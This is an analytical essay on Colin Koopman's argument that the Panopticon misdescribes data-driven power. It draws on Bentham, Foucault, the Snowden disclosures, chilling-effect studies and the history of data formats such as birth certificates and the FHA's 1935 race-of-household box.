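# Colin Koopman's "The Algorithm and the Watchtower": the Panopticon and the power of data

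## What the essay is and how the Panopticon works

*The Algorithm and the Watchtower* is an essay of about 1,600 words by the philosopher Colin Koopman, published in the online magazine The New Inquiry on 29 September 2015. Koopman argues that the Panopticon, an eighteenth-century design for a prison with a watchtower at its centre, poorly describes the power that governments and companies draw from data about people. He calls this power "pan-analytic" rather than panoptic because it works by analysing data about everyone, mostly out of sight.

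Koopman teaches at the University of Oregon. According to the university's *Colin Koopman* page, his work draws on genealogy and pragmatism. Genealogy, the kind of history that the French philosopher Michel Foucault wrote, traces how a present-day practice came to seem natural. Pragmatism, the American school of William James and John Dewey, judges ideas by the difference they make in practice. The essay is for general readers and uses some terms loosely. An algorithm is strictly a step-by-step procedure that computes a result from data, but Koopman often uses the word for the whole apparatus that collects, stores and sorts data.

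### The occasion

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian ran the first of a series of stories about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart. As Amnesty International's *Two Years After Snowden* (2015) recounts, the evidence came from Edward Snowden, who had worked with the NSA. Much of it concerned bulk collection, in which the agency gathered records about whole populations, not only suspects. The journalist Barton Gellman described the scale that December in a Washington Post interview, which Transcend Media Service reposted as *Edward Snowden, after Months of NSA Revelations, Says His Mission's Accomplished* (2013). He wrote that the NSA's systems collected hundreds of millions of email address books and trillions of domestic call logs each year, mostly from people not suspected of anything.

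Koopman opens his essay with two newspaper pieces from the summer of 2015. One is *The World Says No to Surveillance* (Snowden, 2015), a New York Times column for the second anniversary of Snowden's leaks. In it, Snowden celebrated the decision to end the NSA's phone-records programme and warned that other data collection continued. Koopman quotes one line from the column: "As you read this online, the United States government makes a note."

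The other piece was a joint investigation by ProPublica and the Times into AT&T, which Scientific American reprinted as *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"*. According to the NSA documents behind it, AT&T had installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its US internet hubs, and in 2011 it began handing over 1.1 billion domestic cellphone calling records a day. In a 2012 presentation, the agency noted that its corporate partners often filtered the traffic before passing it on. Koopman concludes from the report that an eager spy agency needs willing companies, and that the companies in turn need "you and me" to keep producing updates, comments and clicks.

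Snowden had already referred to Bentham's prison in May 2013, before his identity was public. He was corresponding with Gellman about his reasons for leaking, and Gellman quoted the exchange in a Washington Post article that the Tico Times carried as *To U.S. spying leaker, personal risks were clear*. Snowden objected to the premise that a surveillance programme becomes legitimate as soon as it yields something valuable. "In one step, we've managed to justify the operation of the Panopticon," he wrote. He used the name to mean total surveillance and did not explain how the prison was meant to work. In the same correspondence he called the internet "a TV that watches you", which also describes surveillance in visual terms.

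Koopman objects to picturing the power of data as a Panopticon. He writes that metaphors help determine which kinds of resistance people can imagine, so a bad one does political harm.

### What Koopman had argued in 2014

Several of the essay's ideas were already in print. In *The Age of 'Infopolitics'*, a New York Times column of 26 January 2014, Koopman (2014) asked why people are complacent about mass data collection. He wrote that everyone can say what is wrong with a government that forbids assembly, but most people have only a vague sense that mass data collection is wrong, and after each leak they go back to what they were doing. He attributed this to a missing concept and proposed "infopolitics", a name for the ties between politics and information. He meant the term to cover state surveillance, marketing analytics, automated share trading and disputes over file sharing.

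The column centres on the "informational person", someone whom others treat, and who understands themselves, in terms of their data. Most of Koopman's examples are everyday records, such as passports, college transcripts, credit scores and medical files. He also traces how such records developed. In the late nineteenth century, officials in colonial India adopted fingerprinting, and the French police measured bodies to recognise repeat offenders. Massachusetts led the United States in standardising birth registration. States could then build passport systems and social security numbers on these techniques, and computers later made the records far easier to search and manipulate.

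The column's boldest claim is that information "constitutes who you are" rather than merely describing you. Koopman supports this mainly by asking what would be left of you if someone took away your numbers, cards, accounts and dossiers. The question shows how much a person could no longer do without these records, but not that the records make them who they are. Koopman had little room in a newspaper column to argue for that further point.

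Koopman does not mention the Panopticon in the column. He introduced the contrast with the watchtower in 2015, along with the term "infopower", his name for the kind of power exercised through data about people. The essay omits almost all of the column's history of record-keeping, but Koopman returned to that history at length in his 2019 book, *How We Became Our Data*, which traces the informational person through American paperwork, psychology and property appraisal from the 1910s to the 1930s.

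### Bentham's building

Jeremy Bentham was an English philosopher and the best-known early advocate of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. He described the Panopticon in a series of letters from Russia in 1787. His brother Samuel had come up with the design there for a building of his own. Bentham spent much of the 1790s trying and failing to get a penitentiary built on the plan, so the Panopticon that later writers discuss is a proposal, not a record of how prisoners behaved.

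Bentham begins *Panopticon* by arguing that an institution of this kind works better the more constantly its inspectors watch the inmates. Ideally they would watch every inmate at every instant, but no staff can do that. The next best thing, he reasons, is for each inmate to believe at every instant that he is being watched. The inmate needs some reason to believe this, and he must have no way of finding out that it is false. Nearly every feature of the building either gives him that reason or keeps him from finding out.

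The cells form a ring with the inspector's lodge at the centre. In Bentham's worked example, the ring is 100 feet across and has 48 cells to a storey, so six storeys would hold 288 prisoners. Each cell has a large window in the outer wall and only a light iron grating on the inner side. Daylight passes straight through, so the inspector sees the prisoner outlined against it. The walls between cells extend a few feet past the grating, which keeps prisoners from seeing or plotting with one another. Foucault (1977) writes in *Discipline & Punish* that the inmate "is the object of information, never a subject in communication."

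Hiding the inspector was harder. Blinds on the lodge windows were not enough, because light from the far side would have revealed anyone inside. Bentham therefore partitioned the lodge into quarters and staggered the openings between them, since light could also have passed through an open door. He also planned lamps with reflectors to light the cells at night, and a thin tin tube from each cell to the lodge. The tubes would spare the inspector from shouting. They would also keep the other prisoners from hearing him correct one of them and realizing that his attention was briefly elsewhere.

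The result is a power that Foucault, following Bentham, calls "visible and unverifiable". The prisoner can always see the tower but can never tell whether anyone in it is watching him. Since he might be seen and punished whenever he breaks a rule, it is prudent to behave all the time. Surveillance becomes, in Foucault's words, "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action". Eventually the prisoner polices himself and "becomes the principle of his own subjection". Koopman gives the same account more briefly in his essay, writing that the prisoners "become their own guards".

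Bentham did not think the belief in being watched was enough on its own, though retellings tend to leave this out. In his fifth letter he insists that each man should also be under actual inspection for as much of the time as possible. A prisoner, he says, will try a small offence and, if nothing happens, a larger one, until he learns to tell loose inspection from strict. So the sense of being watched depends on regular inspection, with consequences the prisoner can feel. Foucault, by contrast, holds that perfected power tends to make its actual exercise unnecessary. Bentham's version is more plausible as psychology. It also makes the mechanism more demanding, since an inmate who never learns that he or others have been caught has less and less reason to be careful.

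Such a building needs few guards, because one person at the centre can survey half the cells without changing posture and the rest by turning round. Bentham reckoned that a single inspector could oversee more people than had ever lodged in one house. He wanted the inspector's family to live in the lodge too, since out of boredom they would watch the prisoners as townspeople look out of the window, and nobody would have to pay them. The under-keepers would be as exposed to the head keeper as the prisoners were, and members of the public could come in and look, which would keep the head keeper honest. Inmates who expect to be seen can be held with less iron and thinner walls. Foucault found it striking that almost anyone can run the machine, from any motive, with the same effect on the inmate.

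### From the prison to the school and the barracks

Bentham meant the plan for workhouses, factories, hospitals, madhouses and schools as well as prisons, and his title page lists them. Foucault treated the building as a diagram of how power works in modern institutions generally. He writes that the scheme can be used wherever someone has to impose a task or a form of behaviour on many individuals at once. It divides a crowd into separate people whom a supervisor can count and compare. Once separated, schoolchildren cannot copy or chatter, workers cannot steal or form coalitions, and patients do not infect each other. Foucault closes his chapter by asking whether it is surprising that prisons resemble "factories, schools, barracks, hospitals, which all resemble prisons".

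Foucault calls the kind of power these places share disciplinary power. It trains individuals to conform to a norm, partly by making them watch themselves. He contrasts it with the older power of kings, which was displayed in ceremonies and public executions and punished the criminal's body. Discipline works quietly on everyone in the institution, before any offence has taken place, and measures each person against a standard that nobody fully meets. Besides surveillance from the tower, Foucault describes examinations, experts in normality, and "a file that was never closed", so his account of discipline also includes paperwork.

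Koopman accepts that most of this describes ordinary life. He writes that two centuries after Bentham, people readily act as if someone were always watching, make themselves into conformists nobody would single out, and teach their children to do the same. He doubts only that the model applies to databases and the algorithms that work on them.

### The usual picture of electronic surveillance

An employee whose company may be reading her email, or a shopper under a dark plastic dome that may hold a camera, is in something like the position of a prisoner in the Panopticon. She knows she could be watched but cannot check whether she is. When scholars began to study computerised surveillance, Foucault's book, published in French in 1975, already offered a theory of that position. The sociologist David Lyon titled a chapter of *The Electronic Eye* "From Big Brother to the Electronic Panopticon".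 *Hacking the panopticon* (2008) reports that specialists had embraced Foucault's prison as a central metaphor for online monitoring, despite several mismatches between old prisons and modern computer networks.

Those same specialists began to doubt the Panopticon metaphor early. Lyon was already calling older theories of surveillance frayed and threadbare, and *Surveillance, panopticism, and self-discipline in the digital age* describes a field that used the metaphor widely at first but increasingly found it inadequate for newer tools. Koopman's essay cites none of this literature. He criticizes the metaphor as Snowden and many of his readers still used it in public debate.

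## Why Koopman thinks the Panopticon misdescribes algorithms

Koopman's argument in The New Inquiry is compressed. Written out, it has five steps:

1. The metaphors that people use for power affect which forms of it they recognise and which forms of resistance occur to them.
2. The Panopticon works only on people who know that someone may be watching.
3. Companies and governments collect data about people, and draw inferences from them, mostly without those people noticing.
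4. They act on the resulting portrait of each person whether or not it is accurate.
5. So this power is "pan-analytic" and does not depend on anyone's sense of being seen.

Koopman offers no evidence for the first step, and Snowden is an awkward case for it. He called the surveillance system a Panopticon, yet he did not overlook the database, since the programme whose end he celebrated was a database of phone records that involved nobody watching anyone. A weaker claim is still plausible. Someone who thinks of a watchtower will tend to ask who is spying, and may not ask what a lender does with records that a borrower willingly handed over.

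For the portraits, Koopman draws on a 2014 article by the Dutch journalist Dimitri Tokmetzis. Koopman writes that Google can infer from someone's searches what news she reads on a Sunday, what films she likes on a Friday and probably her taste in pornography. He adds that the NSA can draw conclusions about a reader of his essay partly from who else has read it. Such inferences require combining many records, including other people's, whereas Bentham's inspector learned about a prisoner by looking at that prisoner.

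The point about accuracy marks another difference, which Koopman does not develop. Inmates of a prison that punished at random would soon learn that good behaviour did not protect them, and they would stop policing themselves. For discipline to work, punishment has to roughly match what people do. An inaccurate credit score, however, prevents a borrower from getting a loan just as surely as an accurate one, even if the borrower never hears of it. Accuracy still matters to the lender, who would lose money on worthless scores.

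Koopman writes that people may still be "docile disciplinary subjects" and have also become informational persons. His argument therefore allows for some people behaving more carefully online because they feel watched, but it would be contradicted if data systems got their results mainly through that feeling.

### Measuring instead of watching

Koopman suggests that Bentham's moral philosophy, utilitarianism, may matter more to the world of data than his prison. Utilitarianism assumes that welfare is measurable, so one can add up pleasures and pains and compare the totals. Koopman thinks this sort of calculation now pervades life. It requires behaviour in the form of data, which other algorithms supply, but it does not require anyone to be visible.

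Koopman gives this idea one paragraph and doesn't show how Bentham's thinking led to the modern database. The resemblance is also partial, because a utilitarian measures in order to increase happiness, while an advertiser who ranks people by their likely spending has no such aim. Both turn unlike things into comparable quantities, but insurers and tax collectors could have acquired that habit without Bentham.

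Koopman (2018), in *Infopolitics, Biopolitics, Anatomopolitics*, found a closer connection in Bentham's writings on penal law. Bentham complained that personal names were on "so irregular a footing" because two people could share a name and anyone could try to change theirs. He wanted every person in a nation to have a unique name and proposed that everyone have it indelibly printed on their wrist, as English sailors commonly did. Nobody put the plan into effect, but it was designed to control people by identifying them, without having to watch them, and it could work only if it covered everybody.

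### Who sees whom

Koopman contrasts the "total visibility" of the Panopticon with the invisibility of the algorithm. In doing so, he conflates three questions: whether people can see the watcher, whether the watcher sees them, and whether they know that they may be watched. In some cases, the answer to one is yes and to another is no.

| Case | Can they see the watcher? | Is someone watching or recording? | Do they know someone may be? |
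|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham's prisoner | The tower, but not the inspector | Some of the time | Yes |
| A shopper under a dummy camera | A camera, but no guard | No | Yes, though wrongly |
| An internet user before Snowden's leaks | No | Quite possibly | Mostly not |
| The same user afterwards | No | Quite possibly | Yes |

Self-discipline depends on people knowing that they may be watched. They don't need to see the watcher, since Bentham's inspector was hidden too. The tower made prisoners aware of him, and a rumour or a newspaper story can do the same for an algorithm. An algorithm that runs silently could therefore still discipline anyone who had heard of it. Koopman's readers have heard of such tracking, because he opens by telling them that databases around the world have just registered their interest in surveillance.

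Koopman could reply that general knowledge of this kind is not enough. Bentham's prisoner knows about both the tower and the rules, so he can tell which acts to avoid. Someone who knows that companies profile her usually cannot tell which click will count against her, or who will hold it against her, so she has nothing definite to conform to. Koopman does not put it this way, but his argument is stronger if it rests on this difference rather than on what people can see.

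### The prison's paperwork

One possible objection is that Foucault already counted files as part of discipline. In lectures of 1973–74 he spoke of a "pangraphic panopticism", a system that writes everything down as well as seeing everything. Supervisors graded and recorded what individuals did and passed the information up the hierarchy. If the Panopticon was already a data system, "pan-analytic" may be a new name for its record-keeping.

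Koopman quotes these passages in 2018. He replies, first, that Foucault only mentions such documents and never analyses them in as much detail as surveillance. This is evidence about Foucault's interests, but it does not settle how much the files mattered in actual prisons and hospitals.

His other, more substantial reply is that the same technique can function differently under different kinds of power. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, records served institutions meant to train individuals or manage populations. In the early twentieth century, records became general enough to work outside such institutions, and nearly everyone came to need them. From then on, Koopman counts infopower as a distinct kind of power, alongside discipline and biopower, which regulates living populations. Infopower can overlap with both, as when officials used birth certificates to compile population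 statistics.

Whether records crossed such a threshold is a historical question, and Koopman's evidence for it is in his work on formats. But his reply also changes the argument. He defends the claim that infopower is distinct, but no longer on the grounds that it is invisible. In 2015 he contrasted a visible tower with a silent algorithm, whereas in 2018 he contrasts norms with formats, and one of his examples is the paper form that a patient fills in at a clinic, which is not hidden from her.

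### How many people notice

When Koopman wrote, recent research had shown that people could use an algorithm every day without noticing it. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, recruited to roughly match the US population in age, gender, race and income. According to Social Science Space, the study ran from April to November 2013. An algorithm chose which of their friends' posts users saw in Facebook's News Feed. One question was whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in the feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that the feed was filtered. They assumed that they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

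The researchers then showed each participant the filtered feed beside everything their friends had posted. Several had explained the gaps by assuming that a friend had stopped posting, or had left Facebook over family troubles. One had concluded from not seeing a friend's posts that the two of them were not close. This illustrates Koopman's point better than his own examples do. The algorithm had changed what people believed about their friendships, and it could do so because they did not know it was there.

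Forty people from one area cannot give a reliable national figure, however. The News Feed also governs what users see, while Koopman worries mainly about what others learn about users. A person could be unaware of the filter but know well that Facebook collects data. Users could also detect the filter. Of the 15 who knew about it, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and everyone who opened Facebook more than 20 times a day knew about it.

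Newer figures are mixed. The Lisbon Council reports a 2025 survey by the consumer group Euroconsumers of 3,351 people in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain, in which 42% said they did not even notice algorithms shaping their feeds. This differs from the question in Illinois, since someone can know that a feed is selected and still not notice it while scrolling. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports a consultancy's finding that 94% of regular social media users have taken some action to manage what their feeds show them. Such market research deserves some caution, but platforms have also begun to disclose more. Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring social media users’ experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*, note that Instagram and LinkedIn now tell users why certain posts appear. Koopman's description of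 an algorithm that never announces itself no longer fits these feeds well. It better fits the inferences that companies trade among themselves, which people usually don't see labelled on their screens.

### What people do when they find out

If data surveillance worked without affecting the people under it, news about it should have changed their behavior little. Legal scholars use the term "chilling effect" for the opposite outcome, in which people avoid lawful activities for fear of the consequences. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) looked for one in the traffic to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

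Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the June 2013 disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of about 19%. Penney used a regression to allow for the existing trend and estimated an immediate loss of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May. He also compared these articles with other Wikipedia content to check that readers were not leaving the site altogether.

It is less clear how long the effect lasted. Traffic to the article on Hamas soared during fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. When Penney included those two months, he found a sudden drop but no significant change in the longer trend. His evidence for a lasting decline comes from analyses that exclude them. He later wrote in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* that tens of millions of people were affected, but the traffic data can't establish this because they count page views, not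 people.

The timing supports both Koopman's argument and the comparison with the Panopticon. The NSA's programmes had run for years before June 2013 without giving ordinary readers a reason to avoid an encyclopedia article. The agency could collect its data without anyone censoring themselves, as Koopman's argument implies. But once the programmes were in the news, they affected readers much as Bentham's tower was supposed to affect prisoners.

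Something similar happened after the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision on abortion. According to Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer's *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (2026), Penney and colleagues reported in 2025 that views of Wikipedia articles about period-tracking apps fell. In both cases, a public event made people think about who might see their data.

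Experiments can test the cause more directly. Festic, Büchi and colleagues recruited 827 German-speaking internet users in Switzerland for *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026) and contacted them 19 times over six weeks. Each time, the participants read a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject. A random 70% of the articles also dealt with data surveillance. One control article covered new abortion bans in US states, while its counterpart described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared how others might use the data.

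After reading the surveillance versions, the same people were 0.17 points less comfortable sharing an opinion online, on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information on the subject fell by 13%, and the odds that they would answer a personal question about it fell by 23%. The effects are small, but people were randomly assigned a version, so the articles themselves must have caused them.

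The participants' general sense of being watched barely changed, averaging 3.69 out of 5 after the ordinary articles and 3.77 after the others. So the typical Swiss user already felt watched, which counts against Koopman's third step, at least for 2023, when the experiment ran. Festic and colleagues think this constant feeling had already made people more guarded, and that their experiment measured only a small additional effect. But people may instead get used to feeling watched and carry on. The results can't show which explanation is right, because everyone in the experiment lived with data surveillance.

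Daoust-Braun and colleagues surveyed 898 people from the same population. Those who noticed data surveillance more in everyday life also reported holding back more online, and this link was no weaker among people with a strong need to be online. A single survey cannot show which came first. Knowing about surveillance seems to matter less than feeling watched. In a 2024 experiment that Festic and colleagues summarise, teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection and privacy did not significantly change their behaviour.

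Besides holding back, some users try to steer the algorithm. When Eslami and colleagues heard again from 30 of their Facebook users months after the interviews, 21 had started doing this. Some changed their settings, and some became choosier about clicking "like" because it would affect what they saw later. They were adjusting their behaviour to a machine that observed them, but to get a better feed rather than to stay out of trouble.

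So the panoptic effect is real, and the portraits Koopman describes can produce it. In an interview summarised in Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Penney said that fear of a digital profile that follows people forever can change how they live. But the measured effects are mostly modest, and while Bentham wanted prisoners to restrain themselves, an advertising business wants its users to click more and loses data when they grow cautious. This is good evidence for Koopman's view of commercial data, but weaker evidence when applied to governments, some of which may welcome the caution.

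### Earlier and later alternatives

Others had looked for a replacement for the Panopticon before Koopman. In an essay published in English in 1992, the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze argued that closed institutions such as the prison and the school were giving way to continuous control through codes and passwords. He called the people under it "dividuals", because such systems deal with separable pieces of data rather than whole persons. In 2000 the sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson described a "surveillant assemblage", in which many unconnected systems draw information from people and recombine it into "data doubles". Koopman's composite portraits closely resemble these data doubles.

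Philip Agre, who studied computing and privacy, objected to the visual metaphor in 1994 and proposed "capture" as an alternative to surveillance. A capture system reorganises an activity into standard units so that a computer can track it. A warehouse, for example, might have its workers scan every parcel at every step. Agre associated secrecy with the surveillance model and thought of capture as openly intervening in what people do. Koopman's 2015 essay reverses this by treating the tower as conspicuous and the algorithm as hidden. His later work on formats is closer to Agre's view than the essay is.

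Koopman's main addition to these earlier accounts is the informational person. In Deleuze's account data break the individual into pieces, whereas Koopman thinks that people put themselves together out of data and become attached to the result. The legal theorist Bernard Harcourt made the related argument in *Exposed*, also from 2015, that people now give away information about themselves for pleasure. A reviewer in The Intercept objected that people are compelled as much as tempted, since they don't look after their credit scores for pleasure. Koopman allows for both, describing invitations from friends and companies as well as being told that an online presence is obligatory.

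The media scholar Mark Andrejevic went further than Koopman in 2019. In his account, which Real Life's *Outside the tower* (2019) explains, automated surveillance doesn't rely on self-discipline. It monitors as much as possible to anticipate what people will do and rearrange their choices in advance. "Being watched does not result in the internalization of the monitoring gaze," he writes. He may be right that such systems don't need people to internalize the gaze, but his claim that people don't internalize it conflicts with the Wikipedia figures and the Swiss experiment.

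Bax (2025), in *Rise of the algopticon*, keeps more of the Panopticon than Koopman does. He agrees that visibility has given way to invisibility, and adds that prediction has replaced discipline. But he borrows Hegel's idea that a new stage can cancel an earlier one and still preserve it, so his "algopticon" absorbs the logic of the Panopticon and of several later models. His theory therefore allows for people who censor themselves because they know about the databases. It is also hard to test, because a system that both cancels and preserves discipline is compatible with a large chilling effect, a small one or none.

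## Formats and infrastructures: how people are turned into data

Near the end of his essay in The New Inquiry, Koopman lists the "familiar standardized data" by which people define themselves: school transcripts, health records, credit scores, property deeds and legal identities. He does not explain who standardised them. He writes that "silent algorithms" convert behaviour into data, which other algorithms then analyse. School transcripts fit this description badly, because a teacher turns a year's work into a grade by picking from a short list of letters, and schools kept such records long before they had computers.

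Koopman later called such lists "formats". A format specifies what people can record about someone and in what shape, such as the boxes on a form or the fields of a database. He used neither "format" nor "infrastructure" in 2015, but formats are central to *How We Became Our Data* (2019). In *The Political Theory of Data*, Koopman (2021; in print 2022) complains that scholars use "algorithm" to mean data technology as a whole, a complaint that also applies to his own 2015 essay. He now uses the word strictly, and argues that formats must be in place before any calculation can begin.

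Formats don't fit the essay's contrast between visible and invisible power, because Koopman describes them as "widely visible" in everyday life but almost always overlooked. The patient can read every box on her clinic form, so a leaker like Snowden would have nothing to reveal about it. But she probably doesn't consider that someone chose those boxes and could have chosen others.

### What a format allows

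Koopman holds that there are no data without a format, though formats can be loose or strict. Even names have a format. Some social media sites let users invent a name, while others require their legal name. Most sites and legal registries cannot accommodate a person without a last name, or someone with two last names whose order can switch.

Koopman makes the point precise using the work of Claude Shannon, whose 1948 paper founded information theory. Shannon measured information by the amount of choice available. If a drop-down list has *n* equally likely options, picking one supplies log₂ *n* bits. Two options give 1 bit, three about 1.58 and thirty about 4.9. When the options are not equally likely, the average is lower. For example, if 99 users in 100 pick the same one of two options, each answer supplies about 0.08 bits on average. If there are no alternatives to choose between, there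 is no information.

Shannon's measure of information depends only on how many options there are and how likely each one is. A list of three races and a list of three shirt sizes can carry the same number of bits. Shannon's mathematics therefore supports Koopman's claim that all data have some structure, but it cannot show that the structure is political.

### Two arguments about politics

Koopman offers two arguments for treating formats as political, which he calls dependent and independent. The dependent argument starts from the title of a 1976 textbook by the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, *Algorithms + Data Structures = Programs*. A data structure is roughly what Koopman means by a format. Wirth explained, for instance, that the right method for sorting numbers depends on whether they are in the computer's working memory or in sequential files on a disk. Koopman concludes that if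 algorithms have political effects and depend on formats, then the politics of algorithms already involves the politics of formats.

The fact that algorithms depend on data formats doesn't quite show that formats are political. Algorithms also depend on electricity, and nobody infers that voltage is political. Wirth's different sorting methods also produce the same sorted list. The argument needs the further premise that a different format would have changed what happened to someone. One has to check this case by case, but it is often plainly true. For example, a lender's software can't give a tenant credit for paying her rent on time if no field records it.

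Koopman intends his argument about formats to hold regardless of what algorithms or institutions later do with the data. He compares formats to guns, which are political because they are so effective for killing and so useless for most other things. A gender menu with two options is likewise good for little except assigning users to one of two genders. He also compares how many hours women and men spend changing their names with dozens of bureaucracies after marrying or divorcing.

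Those hours, however, arise because banks and passport offices insist that names match; an unused form burdens nobody. A more modest claim still holds, namely that a format in use limits what everyone who works with the data can do, including people who mean no harm.

### Fastening

Koopman calls the effect of formats on people "fastening", meaning both that a format ties a person to set categories and that it speeds up how others handle her. His 2018 example is an email address, which ties its owner into a network of people who expect replies and lets her reply faster. On social media profiles, users pick their favourite books and films from a database of what others have entered, and they can declare friendship only with people who also have profiles. But they can keep in touch with distant relatives almost effortlessly. The two effects go together because software can process millions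 of profiles quickly only if they share the same fields.

People often fasten themselves to their data willingly. In a symposium on *How We Became Our Data* at Syndicate, an online forum, Corey McCall argued that Koopman neglects how much people want to be subjects of data and measure their days in likes and retweets. Lorenzini (2020), in a review of the book, also thought that desire was missing. Koopman answered that he prefers to describe what people do with their data, because he does not know how to tell whether someone desires a well-organised CV. His caution is sensible in a historian who works from forms and manuals, but it leaves him with little to say about why people keep up profiles that nobody requires.

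### Registering every birth

A format can fasten people only if someone keeps the records and others accept them. In 2018 Koopman called these supports infrastructure. For social media, he included fibre-optic cables, databases and standardised names. His main historical example is birth registration in the United States.

In 1903 the Census Bureau began a campaign to make registration uniform across the states, and it soon set a target of registering at least 90 per cent of births in every state. The country did not meet the target until 1933, after much work by the federal Children's Bureau, medical associations and women's clubs. The campaigners needed a standard certificate, so that every state recorded the same facts, and rules for storing and processing completed certificates. They also needed a way to audit the results, which was harder because they had no reliable count of all births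 to compare with the number registered.

A Children's Bureau pamphlet of 1919 opened with the questions "Who are you? What is your name?" According to the pamphlet, anyone could answer, but some people would have trouble proving their answers, and only someone with a registered birth could "easily establish his age and identity". That phrase illustrates both parts of fastening, because the certificate ties its holder to a recorded name, parentage and birthplace and also gets him through official business faster. But the bureau was promoting registration, so the pamphlet is better evidence of what officials hoped for than of how often Americans had to prove who they were.

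Koopman goes further and writes that people become exactly the people described on their birth certificates. The history supports the narrower claim that bureaucracies came to accept the certificate as settling who a person was, whatever that person thought.

Birth registration is the first of three histories in the book. Gamez (2023), in *Inhuman Hermeneutics of the Self*, matches them to the stages of data processing: registration is the input, personality testing is the processing, and the use of race in property appraisal is the output. On personality, the Syndicate symposium singles out a list of 17,953 English words for character traits that the psychologist Gordon Allport helped to compile. Koopman argues that, strictly speaking, people had no personalities until psychologists formatted them. That is believable if he means scores for extroversion. But Allport's list collected words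 that already existed, and English speakers had been calling one another sad, sagacious and sarcastic for centuries.

### Box N

Redlining is the denial of mortgages based on neighbourhood and race. The US Federal Housing Administration (FHA), created in 1934, insured private mortgages against default. Where the FHA refused to insure mortgages, lenders bore the whole risk and buyers found it harder to borrow.

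Koopman reconstructs the procedure from a manual for surveying residential property, issued in 1935 by the FHA and the Works Progress Administration, a relief agency that employed unemployed people. Enumerators went from door to door with Form B, which had space for 29 facts about each dwelling. Box N was "Race of Household", and its options were White, Negro and Other. The enumerator generally had to make a single entry. If anyone in the household except a servant was not white, he had to assign the whole household to that person's race.

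Under this rule, the survey classed the home of a white man and his Black wife as Negro, but a white couple could employ a Black live-in maid and still be classed as a white household. The rule did not make clear how to class a household with one Black and one Chinese member. The box could supply at most 1.58 bits of information about a family, and it had no "mixed" option. Koopman compares the survey's rule to the one-drop rule, which classed anyone with any known Black ancestry as Black.

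The entries then went into tables and maps. Map legends from the FHA's Los Angeles Housing Survey of April 1940, posted by Columbia University, include a "Race of Household Map", the same phrase as in Box N. A valuator could look up a neighbourhood instead of surveying it himself. In his report, he rated the location partly for "Protection from Adverse Influences", which required him to consider whether "incompatible racial and social groups" were present and how likely they were to move in. The rating then went into a weighted sum.

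Koopman describes this sum as an algorithm for calculating the value of a home. However, the Federal Housing Administration's *Underwriting Manual* (1938) places the rating of location under mortgage risk and covers valuation in a separate part. Race therefore directly affected whether the loan looked safe to insure, apart from any effect on the estimated price.

Recent research in economic history supports much of this path. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022) found in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* that in many cities the FHA evaluated neighbourhoods with block-level information from the census and from New Deal relief programmes. A relief programme of this kind carried out the 1935 survey. The researchers also found that, from its inception, the FHA did not insure mortgages in the low-income urban neighbourhoods where the vast majority of urban Black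 Americans lived.

Their results contradict Koopman on a second agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which bought up mortgages during the Depression and drew the colour-coded maps now associated with redlining. Koopman blames both agencies, which is the usual view according to the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022). But Fishback and colleagues found that HOLC lent broadly in these neighbourhoods and to Black homeowners, and that its maps had little effect on where either agency did business. The maps did not create segregation either. According to the NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021), Black households were concentrated in distressed areas of Northern cities years before HOLC drew its maps. This is a problem for a theory about the power of documents, because HOLC's maps,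 the most notorious documents in this history, seem to have changed little.

The case for Box N's influence is stronger than the case for the maps', since the FHA did use block data, but Box N cannot have been the origin of redlining. The FHA's exclusions go back to its beginnings, and the reasoning behind them is older. Frederick Babcock, who became its chief underwriter, had written in a 1924 textbook that racial and religious factors affect house values. Appraisers wanted racial data before the 1935 form supplied it. The excluded neighbourhoods were also poor, so we cannot tell from the pattern of exclusions alone how much race counted compared with rents and the condition of the buildings.

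The format probably added speed and reach. An appraiser in 1924 could see for himself who lived on a street, but with the survey's tables an official could make the same judgement about thousands of blocks he had never visited.

### Whether infopower is a new kind of power

Koopman thinks cases like these involve a kind of power that Foucault never described. In 2018 Koopman compared it with three kinds that Foucault did describe, looking at what techniques each uses, what it does with them and whom it targets.

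| Kind of power | Techniques | What it does | Whom it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign power | Violence, law, command | Forbids and permits | Legal citizens and enslaved subjects |
| Disciplinary power | Surveillance, examination, drilling | Normalises | Individual bodies |
| Biopower | Demographics, statistics, security | Regulates | Living populations |
| Infopower | Formats and forms | Fastens | Informational persons |

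Disciplinary power and biopower work through norms, by which people can be judged more or less normal. Formats determine what a record can contain, and they don't have to rank anyone. In practice, these kinds of power overlap. D'Cruz (2019), in a review of *How We Became Our Data*, lists the stated aims of birth registration as tracking people's movements, managing public health and protecting legal rights. Koopman grants that these aims fit biopower and sovereign power, and claims only that infopower was a further layer.

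Koopman also admits that the table is an abstraction. Its last row is partly true by definition, since an informational person is more or less someone whom formats have fastened, so the evidence has to come from the archives. Verena Erlenbusch-Anderson made this point in the Syndicate symposium when she warned Koopman not to assume that Foucault's concepts apply to a country Foucault had not studied. Koopman replied that he had kept testing the concepts on his documents, and that they explained some functions of the records but failed to explain many of the most important ones.

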